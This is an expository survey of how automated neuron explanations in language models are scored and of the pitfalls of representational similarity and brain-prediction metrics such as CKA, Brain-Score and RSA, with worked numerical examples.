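The team, at the AI company OpenAI, studied GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) describe how the procedure begins in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*. The OpenAI team ran 60,000 random excerpts through GPT-2 XL, each 64 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4, a much larger model, the five excerpts that contained the highest activations, with the activation listed beside each token. GPT-4 then wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.

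A separate run of GPT-4, called the simulator, received only the explanation and some new excerpts. It predicted the neuron's activation on each token. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted activations p and the real ones a, across all the tokens in all the excerpts:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √( Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)² ),

where ā and p̄ are the means.

Suppose a neuron fires on "stop", but only after "don't", and the new text is "don't stop at the stop". The text has five tokens if "don't" counts as one.

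| Token | Real activation | Predicted from "the word *stop*" | Predicted from "*stop* after *don't*" |
|---|---|---|---|
| don't | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| stop | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| at | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| stop | 0 | 10 | 0 |

For the broader explanation, the means are 2 and 4, the products add to 60, and the two sums of squares are 80 and 120. The score is 60/√9,600, or 0.61. The narrower explanation scores 1. But if the text had been "don't stop here my friend", both explanations would have led to the same predictions and scored 1. The example has some basis in fact. The paper's list of contributions credits Leo Gao with finding a "don't stop" neuron and with first noticing that the explanations were too broad.

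This test is stricter than the usual encoding model in one way, because it has no weights to fit and the explanation alone must predict the neuron's activity. The recorded activity also contains no noise, so a low score can't be due to recording error.

### Most of the scores were low

The team explained all 307,200 neurons in the model's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. OpenAI's announcement, which shares the paper's title, reported that over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8 but that the vast majority scored poorly. It added that most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting". *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) sampled 400 neurons from the published data and found an average score of 0.16, which, when squared, corresponds to less than 3% of the variance.

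Those averages come from scoring each neuron on a mixture of random excerpts and excerpts that activate it strongly, because most neurons fire so rarely that a purely random selection might contain no activity to predict. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, that scores fell in deeper layers, and fell steeply when the team applied the method to models larger than GPT-2 XL.

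A low score could mean that GPT-4 wrote a bad explanation, that it simulated a good one badly, or that no short explanation fits the neuron. There is some evidence for each. People hired by the team wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did, and people were also better simulators. Lee and colleagues raised the average score of a less capable explainer, GPT-3.5, from 0.096 to 0.125 on random neurons by giving it plain text followed by a list of the most active tokens. The same change made no significant difference to GPT-4's score.

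The neurons are probably a large part of the problem. As *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) recounts, the OpenAI team acknowledged that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so they also looked for directions (weighted combinations of neurons) that would be easier to explain. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the direction to fit the simulated activations better, and repeated these steps. In one layer, this produced an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for individual neurons. The procedure selected directions for their high scores, so the result shows that directions with good explanations exist, but not that the network uses them.

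### Putting the simulated activity back into the network

Correlation treats all errors in activation alike, although some may matter much more than others to what the model writes next. The team had a more expensive test for this. They replaced a neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 XL was running, and measured how much its predictions for the next token changed. For comparison, they replaced the neuron's activations with their overall average. The score is

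1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with average activation).

They measured the change in the model's predictions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how different two sets of probabilities are. If substituting the average activation changes the predictions by 0.020 and substituting the simulated activations changes them by 0.005, the score is 0.75. A score of 0 means that the simulated activations preserve the model's behaviour no better than the average activation does.

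Atkinson and Feucht report that the team mostly relied on correlation, which it found to be a reasonable proxy for this test. The team also checked that people preferred explanations with higher scores, because an explanation might help GPT-4 predict the activity in a way that a human reader couldn't follow.

### One method for neurons and voxels

Also in 2023, *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models*, by Singh, Hsu and colleagues, applied one method to both language models and the brain. The method works on any "text module", their term for anything that turns text into a number. Examples include a neuron's average activation over a sentence and an encoding model that predicts one fMRI voxel's response to a story.

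The method first runs many three-word phrases through the module. GPT-3 summarises 30 phrases chosen at random from the 50 that produce the highest output, and proposes five explanations. For each explanation, GPT-3 then writes ten sentences that fit it and ten that don't. The explanation's score is the difference between the module's average outputs for the two sets, measured in standard deviations of its normal output. If sentences about cooking raise the output by one standard deviation more than unrelated sentences do, "cooking" scores 1.

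In this test, GPT-3 writes the text based on the explanation, whereas OpenAI's test used text already in the sample. If the explanation were "the word *stop*", GPT-3 would write sentences in which "stop" follows many different words. The module's output would be low for many of these sentences, which would reduce the score.

To test the method's accuracy, Singh and colleagues built 54 artificial modules that responded to known topics. The method recovered the topic in 88% of cases. Atkinson and Feucht suspect this figure is too high, because the phrases came from the same collections of text that defined the topics. Accuracy fell to 67% with phrases from an unrelated collection.

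The team next explained 1,500 recurring patterns of activity in each of 13 layers of BERT, a language model from 2018, and the explanations scored 1.77 on average. In a comparison with 31 explanations that people had written in an earlier study, the automatic ones averaged 1.6 and the human ones 1.0. But the method had the advantage of keeping the highest-scoring of its five candidates, while the human explanations were not selected this way.

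The brain data came from three people who each listened to more than 20 hours of stories in a scanner. The team fitted an encoding model to each voxel, using features from the language model LLaMA, and explained 1,500 voxels whose models predicted well. One voxel's model gave high values to "sliced cucumber" and "cut the apples", and its explanation was "food preparation". The voxel explanations had an average score of 1.27, slightly below those for BERT's early layers and slightly above those for its last ones. They were more often about social relationships and physical actions than the explanations for BERT, which agrees with earlier findings on how the cortex responds to language.

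These scores test explanations against the encoding models rather than the brain. If a model predicts a voxel's responses to stories well but its responses to cookery books badly, an explanation can describe the model perfectly and still be wrong about the voxel. Singh and colleagues found some evidence that their explanations also held for brain responses to new text, and proposed testing them in further scans.

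### Good scores with poor explanations

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested OpenAI's best explanations more strictly. They randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8. They reasoned that a neuron explained as "days of the week" should fire on every day of the week and on nothing else.

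To test the "all" part, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation and write a sentence containing each one. Precision is the share of these sentences in which the neuron fires. To test "nothing else", they searched a large body of text for words that activate the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fitted the explanation. Recall is the share of these words that fitted. They checked GPT-3.5's sentences by hand and found over 95% of them valid.

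Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. The "days of the week" neuron fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and a neuron for "color-related words" did not fire on "magenta". Within this group of 300, explanations with higher OpenAI scores did no better on the new tests (the correlation was −0.1), though those scores varied little, all falling between 0.8 and 1. Huang and colleagues also counted any activation above zero as firing, so a faint response to an unrelated word lowers recall as much as a strong one but hardly affects a correlation.

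Low precision is harder to excuse, and they showed how OpenAI's score can miss it. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but the explanation says "the years 2000 and 2001". Five of the ten scoring excerpts are ones that activate the neuron strongly, so they contain "2000". The explanation fails only if "2001" turns up, most likely in one of the five random excerpts. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of that is

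1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.005.

In the other 99.5% of cases the explanation scores perfectly, even though half of what it claims is false.

The remedy is to search for counterexamples. OpenAI had already raised its scores by having GPT-4 suggest counterexamples and revise its explanations based on how the neuron responded to those examples. MAIA, a later system for image networks that Atkinson and Feucht describe, goes further by letting a language model generate or edit pictures, observe how a unit responds, and plan the next experiment.

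Some explanations are too vague to test conclusively. More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to", and with a similar wording such as "mentions of pizza and related food items", it is unclear whether pasta counts. Huang and colleagues suggest that explanations might be better written in a programming language.

### Do the explained neurons affect what the model writes?

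Huang and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the neurons to represent the concepts in their explanations. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. While the model processes this sentence, an experimenter can replace one neuron's activation with the activation it had for "The year after 2000 is". If the rest of the network gets the year only from that neuron, the answer should change to 2001.

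They looked at neurons whose explanations mentioned numbers, verbs, time expressions or locations, which make up 27% of explanations. For each concept they devised two tasks, such as changing a verb to the past tense or naming a country's capital. They transplanted activations for 1% to 100% of the neurons in a layer or group of layers, choosing the neurons at random, by OpenAI's scores for explanations that mentioned the concept, or by how closely their activity tracked the concept in the test sentences.

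For every concept except numbers, changing neurons chosen by their explanations altered the answers about as often as changing random neurons. For numbers, the neurons chosen by their explanations did better than random ones but much worse than those chosen by their activity. No task was found in which changing a single neuron had the expected effect.

In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activity best tracked the concept accounted for 80% of the effect. Activity was therefore a useful guide to influence, at least for large groups of neurons, and the problem was GPT-4's descriptions of the activity. It may also be unrealistic to expect any one neuron to change an answer, since a layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 of them and many may carry overlapping information.

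### Cheaper tests for millions of features

By 2024 many researchers had switched from neurons to sparse autoencoder features, which respond to fewer unrelated things. A single autoencoder can have millions of features, and simulating each feature's activation on every token would take a great deal of compute. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced five scores that require less compute.

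Two tests, detection and fuzzing, have a model answer yes-or-no questions. In detection, the model reads an explanation and a text and judges whether the feature is active anywhere in the text. In fuzzing, some of the tokens are marked, and the model judges whether those tokens fit the explanation. A common score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of active cases the model accepts and the share of inactive cases it rejects. A model that accepts 9 of 10 active cases and rejects 7 of 10 inactive ones scores 0.8, while random guessing gives 0.5 on average.

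EleutherAI, the research group that released the software, says simulation scoring favours high recall over precision in explanations. Yes-or-no tests give inactive texts the same weight as active ones. However, random inactive texts are unlikely to contain near misses, such as "stop" without "don't", so a broad explanation can still score well.

The tests are cheap. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used this software to explain 540 features for about $50, including $45 for scoring. Simulation is also still used. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) has Google's Gemini Flash predict activations on a scale from 0 to 10, and uses the correlation between predicted and real activations alongside three other scores.

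### High scores without an explanation

Chen measured how well a rule could do on these tests without using the explanation. The study examined fuzzing results for 500 features of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features. Most of the texts that activated a feature were 17 tokens long, with the strongest activation on the middle token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models given the explanations.

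Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens it marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the software. If the marks in inactive texts were placed randomly instead, the rule's score would fall to 0.880. But a rule that only counts the marks, regardless of position, scored 0.969 because inactive texts had more of them.

OpenAI's data had a similar flaw. Its files list each neuron's five most activating excerpts first. Predicting the same activity for every token in those five excerpts and no activity elsewhere gave an average correlation of 0.227, higher than GPT-4's 0.160. GPT-4 wasn't given the order, so it can't have used this rule. But the comparison shows that a simulator can get much of its score by identifying which excerpts activate a neuron, without identifying which words do.

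The explanations can still help predict feature activity. Chen had another model, Jev, predict activity on ordinary passages, cut so that a token's position gave no clue to the answer. Jev scored 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with explanations shuffled between features. The study did not find that the flaws change which features score best, but it tested only 49 features for this. Chen recommends reporting, next to every result, the best score that a rule can achieve without the explanation.

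Heap and colleagues (2026), whom Chen cites, found that autoencoders also get good scores on language models with random weights. An accurate description of when a feature is active is therefore not evidence that the model learned the feature in training or uses it.

### When a neuron fires and what it does

Even a perfect explanation of when a neuron fires would leave out how its firing affects the rest of the model. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might cause the model to capitalize the next word, or it might add one to a count of sentences. The explanation "fires on full stops" would be equally accurate in both cases.

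The same is true of unit B in the earlier toy network, which detects when both inputs are on. The network outputs A − 2B, where A is the number of active inputs, so the output is 1 when exactly one input is on. If the network computed A − B instead, the output would be 1 when at least one input is on. If the connection from B had a weight of 0, the output would be the number of active inputs. B's activity depends on the connections into it, which are the same in all three networks, so the explanation "fires when both inputs are on" would get a correlation of 1 in each. B's effect differs between them because it depends on the connections out of B.

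OpenAI's replacement test would not distinguish the first two networks either. The simulated activity would match B's real activity exactly, and the rest of each network would use it as before. The test shows whether an explanation predicts the activity well enough to preserve its effects, but an explanation can pass without describing those effects.

Intervention scoring, one of the scores that Paulo and colleagues introduced, addresses this directly by changing a feature's activity and assessing whether the effect on the model's output has a clear interpretation. They found that it could explain some features that the other methods missed. An experimenter could force the full-stop neuron to fire in the middle of a sentence. If the neuron controls capital letters, the next word should become more likely to start with one. If it counts sentences, the effect might not appear until the model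 has to output the number of sentences.

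## What besides shared computation can change a score?

The rule that beat language models at judging marked tokens didn't need an explanation, because the layout of the test revealed the answers. Scores that compare whole networks, or a network with a brain, can mislead for equally mundane reasons. They depend on the formula, how many stimuli and units the researcher sampled, how widely a network spreads its activity, and how she split the recordings into training and test data.

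### Moving some of the stimuli

Systems A and B from the earlier examples differ only in that B's first unit responds three times as strongly. This puts stimuli 2 and 4 two steps farther along the first axis in B and leaves stimuli 1 and 3 in the same place. A classifier that checks whether the first unit's response exceeds 0.5 sorts the stimuli into the same two pairs in both systems. Yet CKA between the systems is only 0.78, and it would approach 0.71 if B's first unit responded more and more strongly.

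Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out this limit for any set of activity patterns. Suppose a share ρ of the stimuli stay put and the rest all move the same distance in the same direction. As that distance grows, CKA between the original patterns and the altered ones approaches

ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖²/E × √D.

Here m is the average pattern of the stimuli that stayed put, and E is the average squared length of all the original patterns, both measured from the overall mean. D is the effective dimensionality, an estimate of how many dimensions the activity uses. It equals (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λs are the variances along the activity's principal components (perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the activity varies along them). System A varies equally in two directions, so D is 2. Half its stimuli stay put, ‖m‖² is ¼ and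 E is ½, which gives 1 × ½ × √2, or 0.71.

The limit is usually much lower when activity has many dimensions. Davari and colleagues drew 10,000 points from each of two neighbouring cubes in 1,000 dimensions, then moved one cube away from the other. The points within each cube kept their relative positions, but CKA soon fell below 0.2. The formula gives a limit of about 0.11. CKA gives most weight to the directions with the most variance. Once the cubes are far apart, the gap between them accounts for nearly all the variance, so CKA is in effect comparing the original arrangement with a division of the points into two groups.

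The same thing happened in a network trained on CIFAR-10. The team took the activity that 10,000 images evoked in the last layer before the output, and shifted the activity for one class in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and shifted activity fell almost to 0, although a single classifier could classify the images from either version with over 90% accuracy. Shifting the activity for just one image also lowered CKA drastically, though the shift had to be much larger.

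They then retrained networks to keep the same outputs while matching a chosen chart of CKA scores between layers. They could make the first and last layers look alike, or all the layers, with only a slight loss of accuracy. They could also remove the blocks of similar layers that other researchers had found in wide networks. In one network whose layers had come to look alike, training had moved its representations of a set of images from a single class away from the rest, though the researchers hadn't specified that method.

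Most of these changes were deliberate, and Davari and colleagues accept that some may rarely occur in practice. But they cite a 2022 study by Nguyen and colleagues, which found that a few dominant images caused the blocks in ordinary large networks. Like Williams, they recommend using several measures, and they also advise saying what kind of similarity each one captures. Plotting the activity is also worthwhile, because it makes it easy to see a cluster of images far from all the others, which a single score doesn't show.

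### Losing a distinction that matters

CKA can also stay high when a system loses information. Suppose an experimenter deletes B's second unit. The remaining unit responds to the four stimuli with 0, 3, 0 and 3, so the damaged system no longer distinguishes stimulus 1 from stimulus 3, or 2 from 4. CKA between B and the damaged system is 9/√82, or about 0.99. System A makes every distinction that B makes, but its CKA with B is only 0.78.

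Ding and colleagues tested CKA in 2021 by removing the directions in which a layer's activity varied least. According to Davari and colleagues, CKA hardly changed even when the removal significantly reduced the accuracy of classifiers trained on the layer. Researchers could check any similarity measure in a similar way, by damaging a representation by increasing amounts and seeing whether the similarity score falls along with classifier accuracy. A measure that passes for one kind of damage may still fail for another, so the damage should resemble the differences the researcher wants to study.

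High CKA can also hide differences between early layers. Davari and colleagues compared a network that had learned to classify CIFAR-10, one that had memorised random labels for the same images, and an untrained one. The early layers had high CKA scores across all three, but their filters looked very different, and classifiers trained on the layers showed that their features were not equally useful.

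### Changing a Brain-Score without changing the answers

Regression scores can also change when a network's outputs do not. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) describes a way to alter a trained network's internal features while holding its outputs fixed. The study applied this method to the vision network that led Brain-Score's neural leaderboard, using the benchmark's recordings from 168 sites in macaque IT. The network's score varied from 0.618 to 0.719, a range of 0.101, while the range across all the models in the comparison was 0.075. The highest-scoring version scored higher than every trained model.

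The score is meant to measure internal resemblance, so it can reasonably change when the internal features do. But people use the ranking to learn which designs and training tasks make networks more like the brain. If one network's score can change by more than the gap between the best and worst models without any change in its outputs, a small lead is poor evidence that its design makes it more brain-like. Small leads are common, and *System identification of neural systems* (2023) found a standard deviation below 0.03 among the scores of networks with markedly different designs.

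The choice of measure can also change a score. The 2024 thesis *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* compared 141 neurons from MT, a visual area that responds to motion, with models that differed in one training setting. Ridge regression barely separated the models, while another alignment score separated them clearly. Models may therefore tie on regression scores because regression is insensitive to their differences, not because they are similar. The clearer separation doesn't prove that the second score picks the better model.

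### Too few stimuli or too few neurons

CKA can be high even between systems that respond at random, which is the chance similarity that Gröger and colleagues corrected for. It comes from the tables of products that CKA compares. A pattern's product with itself is a sum of squares, so it is always positive, and the diagonals of the two tables match even if the systems have nothing in common. The products of different patterns are as likely to be negative as positive, so on average they contribute nothing to the match. With n stimuli and p units in each system, the expected CKA is roughly

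p/(p + n).

With 100 units, the error falls from 0.33 for 200 stimuli to 0.01 for 10,000. It grows with the number of units.

Recording only some of a brain area's neurons creates a different error. Suppose activity in an area varies equally along 50 dimensions and each neuron responds to a random mixture of them. If an experimenter records two separate sets of 50 neurons from this area, using a very large number of stimuli, CKA between the sets should be 1 but will be about 0.5. The score is too low because CKA's denominator compares each set with itself, which includes comparing each neuron with itself, and this makes the denominator too large. In brain recordings, this error lowers CKA while the other raises it, so it may be hard to tell whether a given score is too high or too low.

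Researchers can correct both errors by leaving out the comparisons that cause them. A 2012 method by Song and colleagues excludes each stimulus's product with itself, and a 2025 method by Chun and colleagues also excludes comparisons of a neuron with itself. These corrections remove the bias from each of the three quantities in the CKA formula. But CKA then divides one estimate by the square root of the product of the other two, which introduces bias again. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) proves that CKA has no unbiased estimator. Researchers can reduce the bias, though this often increases random error.

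Centered kernel distance (CKD) uses the same three quantities without dividing them. If S(X,Y) stands for the match between the centred tables of X and Y, then

CKD² = S(X,X) + S(Y,Y) − 2S(X,Y).

This calculation only adds and subtracts three parts, so unbiased estimates of the parts give an unbiased estimate of the whole. Each table is first divided by the number of units so that large systems don't automatically get large values.

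Xiong and colleagues also derived that the random error depends on the sum 1/M + 1/N₁ + 1/N₂, where M is the number of stimuli and N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of neurons sampled from the two systems. With 100 stimuli and 50 neurons from each system, the sum is 0.05. Showing 10,000 stimuli instead would only reduce it to 0.04, whereas recording 100 neurons from each system would reduce it to 0.03. They therefore advise keeping the numbers of stimuli and neurons roughly equal, allowing for cost. How fast the error shrinks doesn't depend on how complex the stimuli are, so comparing responses to natural photographs need not take vastly more data than comparing responses to simple patterns.

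The team checked these predictions on random networks, networks trained on ImageNet, and recordings from V1, V4 and IT in two monkeys. The error shrank much as the theory predicted. Showing each stimulus once is enough for an unbiased estimate if the noise between repeats is independent across neurons. Neurons often share noise, however, and then each stimulus must be shown twice.

CKD depends on the scale of the responses, a disadvantage that CKA was designed to avoid. If one system is a copy of another with every response doubled, CKA is 1 but CKD is not 0. A researcher comparing firing rates with an artificial network's activations, whose scale is arbitrary, would first have to choose a common scale. Xiong and colleagues leave that problem to future work, and they don't claim that CKD is a better measure in general.

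### How much the networks learned from

Corrections of this kind deal with the stimuli used to compare networks. The data used to train them can also affect how similar they become. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained pairs of identical networks on separate samples of noisy data that followed the same rule. In the simplest case, the networks were linear and the theory gives the correlation between the directions that the two networks learn. If there are n training examples, d inputs, and n is greater than d, the correlation is

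SNR / (SNR + 1/(n/d − 1)),

where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the variance of the rule's weights divided by the variance of the noise. With an SNR of 5, the correlation is 0.83 when there are twice as many examples as inputs, 0.33 when there are 10% more, and 0 when the numbers are equal. With fewer examples than inputs, a companion formula applies, and the correlation rises again to 0.36 when there are half as many examples as inputs. The low point comes where a network has just enough freedom to fit its training data exactly. There each network bends its weights severely to fit the noise in its own sample, and the noise differs between samples.

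Convolutional networks trained on separate parts of CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern. They became less alike as Umar and Laio replaced more labels with random ones, and were least alike near the point where they could just fit their training data. The researchers measured similarity by how well the nearest neighbours in one network predicted those in the other, so CKA might behave differently.

These networks did learn different representations, so the low scores aren't measurement errors. But someone who compared two designs trained on different amounts of data might mistakenly attribute a difference in similarity to the designs. Networks with more similar representations also haven't necessarily learned better. In the linear networks with few training examples, cleaner data made representations more alike but predictions on new data worse.

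### Does regression simply reward more dimensions?

Regression can give a network's features any weights, so a network with more varied features is more likely to match a neuron. Suppose pictures can vary along 1,000 dimensions and a brain area responds to ten of them. A network that represents 500 dimensions chosen at random will include about five of the ten, and regression can give the rest weights near zero. A network that represents only 20 random dimensions will probably include none of the ten. The first network will predict the area better, even on new pictures, although nothing in its design or training made it resemble the brain.

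In *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, Elmoznino and Bonner (2024) found signs of this in real networks. They estimated the effective dimensionality of 568 network layers from responses to 10,000 photographs, then used each layer to predict activity at 168 sites in monkey IT. Layers with higher effective dimensionality predicted IT much better. This was also true when they compared the same layer across networks, which rules out depth and number of units as explanations. They found similar but weaker relationships in several other visual areas, though not in monkey V1, where the test pictures were simple textures.

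They don't regard dimensionality as an artefact. All their scores came from new pictures, so overfitting can't explain the result, and RSA showed the same relationship without fitting any weights. Networks with more dimensions were also better at learning 50 new object categories from 50 pictures each, which is useful for an animal that keeps meeting unfamiliar things. But they acknowledge that their theory predicts better scores for such networks even if the brain's activity has few dimensions, so a high score may show that a network has a rich set of features without showing that the brain has a similar set.

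Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2024) take the objection further in *Does Maximizing Neural Regression Scores Teach Us About the Brain?* They argue that neuroscientists never agreed on what makes a model good, used predictivity as a substitute, and then selected models that scored well on it. As a result, they say, the field has mostly rediscovered which properties make linear regression work. They call this an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it.

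Their opinion piece opens with a case in which the models that best predicted a neural circuit did not match some of its key properties. The broader dispute concerns grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex that fire when an animal reaches any of several evenly spaced places. In 2021, Nayebi and colleagues reported that networks trained on navigation predicted entorhinal activity better than older models built around grid cells. In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the results of such networks depended more on incidental design choices than on the task.

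If every unit in a network responds to a single place, adding together the units for a set of evenly spaced places produces the response of a grid cell. Regression could therefore predict grid cells well from a network that has none. The regression score is relevant evidence that the network carries the same information about location as the brain, but a researcher who claims that it contains the same kinds of cell has to look at its individual units.

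### Having the right dimensions

The strongest evidence against a purely dimensional explanation comes from Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*. They divided a network's prediction error among its principal components:

error = Σ WᵢEᵢ.

Wᵢ is the share of the neural responses' variance that lies along component i, and Eᵢ is the fraction of that variance that regression fails to predict. Eᵢ depends on how much the network varies along each component and on the number of training pictures. Regression needs fewer pictures to learn from components along which the network varies more.

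Suppose a network has a strong component with E = 0.1 and a weak one with E = 0.8. If 90% of a neuron's variance lies along the strong component and the rest along the weak one, the total error is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.17. If 90% lies along the weak component, the error is 0.73. The network's effective dimensionality is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

Canatar and colleagues applied this theory to 516 layers from 32 vision networks. Its predictions closely matched the errors they measured, while effective dimensionality did not predict those errors well. They then calculated the error a trained network would have with an untrained network's variances, and vice versa. In IT, most of the benefit of training came from the W terms, meaning that training helped mainly by aligning the network's strong components with the directions in which IT varies. Having more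 dimensions did little to reduce the error. This supports the argument that learning to recognise objects makes a network more like IT. In V1, however, the variances were the main reason early layers predicted responses better than late ones.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Elmoznino and Bonner mostly compared networks of one type, and averaged each feature over the whole picture before measuring dimensionality. They warn against comparing effective dimensionality across different designs. Canatar and colleagues included transformers and recurrent networks, and kept every unit at every position. Dimensionality may therefore help explain differences among similar networks but be almost useless for comparing dissimilar ones. The number of features seems to matter even less. Kubilius and colleagues found that layers with more features predicted V4 slightly better (a correlation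 of 0.46 above 1,000 features) and IT no better.

Canatar and colleagues' analysis raises two more problems for rankings. First, the order of models may depend on how many pictures the researcher uses for training, because weak components contribute only when there are many pictures. A benchmark could address this by reporting scores for several training set sizes. Second, models with equal scores can have different errors. Adversarial training, which makes a network resist tiny deceptive changes to a picture, hardly affected the total error for V2, V4 and IT, but it concentrated the error in fewer components.

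### Time, sentence length and position

The language studies had a more basic problem with how they chose test data. Brain recordings change slowly, so activity during one sentence resembles activity during the next. Suppose a slow drift makes a voxel's responses to five consecutive sentences 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8. An experimenter who assigns sentences to the test set at random may train on the second and fourth and test on the third. The average of the second and fourth responses is 1.4, which matches the third exactly without using any information about what the sentence says.

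Feghhi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed datasets that earlier studies had split in this way. A trivial feature that only encoded closeness in time predicted the recordings better than large language models did, and it accounted for most of the variance the models had explained. The remedy is to hold out a continuous stretch of the recording, such as a whole passage, so that the sentences on either side of a test sentence are usually in the test set too.

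Feghhi and colleagues then used continuous test sets to find out why untrained language models had scored surprisingly well. Once a regression included each sentence's length and position, adding an untrained model explained no further variance. This is a simpler explanation than the suggestion that the models' design made their processing more like the brain's. In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues had used a control that gave each word fixed random numbers. Those numbers don't directly encode sentence length or position, which may be why the control didn't reveal the problem.

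This result removes an argument for the brain-like design of language models, but trained models may still predict something of interest. Testing this requires measuring how much they add to the simple features on a continuous test set, which a score for the model alone doesn't show. If sentence length and position explained 10% of the variance, a language model 12%, and all of them together 13%, only three percentage points would be evidence that the model captures anything beyond length and position.

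*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026), a single-author preprint from May, applied much stricter controls to three sets of brain recordings. Language-model features had to predict brain activity better than both a simple baseline and the best of several controls, which included random features and the model's own features shifted in time. They also had to reproduce the pattern of relationships between brain sites, lose predictive power selectively when Jia removed a feature such as how surprising each word was, and come close to the agreement between repeated brain recordings. None of the 146 final comparisons passed any of the four tests.

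That result is weaker than it sounds. In the main test of prediction, the models' raw correlations with brain activity were positive in only 35 of 414 cases, so in most cases the models had no predictive success for the controls to explain. Simple signals such as the onset of words did predict the recordings, so the problem may lie in the models' features or in how Jia fitted them. Taking the best of several controls also makes the test harder to pass, since one of them may do well by luck. Jia acknowledges that the controls may remove some genuine effects of language, and that the models were small, with at most about 1.7 billion parameters.

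*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) offers evidence that language models match the brain through more than timing and sentence length. It reports on models trained to predict brain activity poorly while still predicting words well on the same texts. These models did worse on tests of linguistic competence, especially those involving meaning and grammar. Removing a match based only on timing and sentence length should have done little harm to their grasp of grammar. But the training could also have damaged the models in ways unrelated to the brain, so the most informative comparison is with models trained just as hard to lose some other information, such as the position of each sentence.

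## Can two networks score as alike and compute differently?

Better formulas, larger samples and stricter test sets can remove many of the distortions in similarity and prediction scores, but even an accurate score might be high for two systems that work differently. Brain recordings can't show whether this happens, because nobody knows how the brain produces them. Researchers have therefore tested this on networks they built or altered themselves, so they knew beforehand how the networks differed.

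### Different features, same distances

One system might respond only to an object's shape and another only to its surface. The first scores each object on how far it is from round, and the second on how dull it is. A light bulb scores 1 on both, a balloon 2 and a dog 9. The distances between the three objects are 1, 7 and 8 in each system, so RSA scores them as a perfect match. Adding a porcelain dog, which scores 9 for shape like the dog and 1 for dullness like the light bulb, lowers the correlation between the two sets of distances to −0.12.

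Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, call the false match a "mimic effect" and the score's dependence on the choice of stimuli a "modulation effect". Both occur because shape and shine are correlated in some sets of objects and not in others.

They produced the same effects in networks with a standard convolutional design, VGG-16, trained to classify CIFAR-10 photographs. They trained one network on ordinary photographs and others on copies in which the position of a single altered pixel indicated the category. The first network ignored the pixel, while the others relied on it entirely, classifying perfectly with it and close to chance without it.

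In one set of copies, the researchers gave nearby pixels to categories that the ordinary network represented as similar, and distant pixels to those it represented as different. On test pictures that included the pixels, the RSA score between the pixel network and the ordinary one was about as high as between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower when the pixel positions were unrelated to the ordinary network's distances between categories.

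The trick also worked with recordings from macaque IT. The researchers added small patches to the pictures the monkeys had seen, positioning them according to the distances between the neural responses. A network that relied only on the patches matched IT as well as one trained on ImageNet and then on the unaltered pictures.

An ordinary photograph collection is unlikely to contain pixels arranged to match a monkey's brain. The pixel and patch networks also scored poorly on pictures without the clue, so changing the stimuli was enough to show that their high scores depended on it. But Dujmović and colleagues argue that ordinary categories can create similar coincidences. Dogs resemble cats more than they resemble aeroplanes in shape, colour and texture, so a system that uses any one of these features may produce roughly the same distances as a system that uses another. In a last experiment,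 they placed the clues according to the hierarchy of categories alone, with clues for animate things in one part of the picture and clues for inanimate things in another. They concluded that misleadingly high scores are plausible with image sets that researchers routinely use.

The images for that experiment came from the set on which human and monkey IT had matched closely. Very crude features probably don't explain that match, but it is harder to rule out that two systems separate faces from bodies using different features, because the images differ in many ways at once.

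### One network in place of the brain

A score that is too high for every model can still be useful for choosing between them. *System identification* experiments test this by replacing the brain with an artificial network and checking whether the score correctly identifies that network's design. In *System identification of neural systems*, six vision networks each served as the target in turn. Three were convolutional, and the others were the recurrent network CORnet-S, a vision transformer and a "mixer", which combines information from different patches of an image through ordinary weighted sums.

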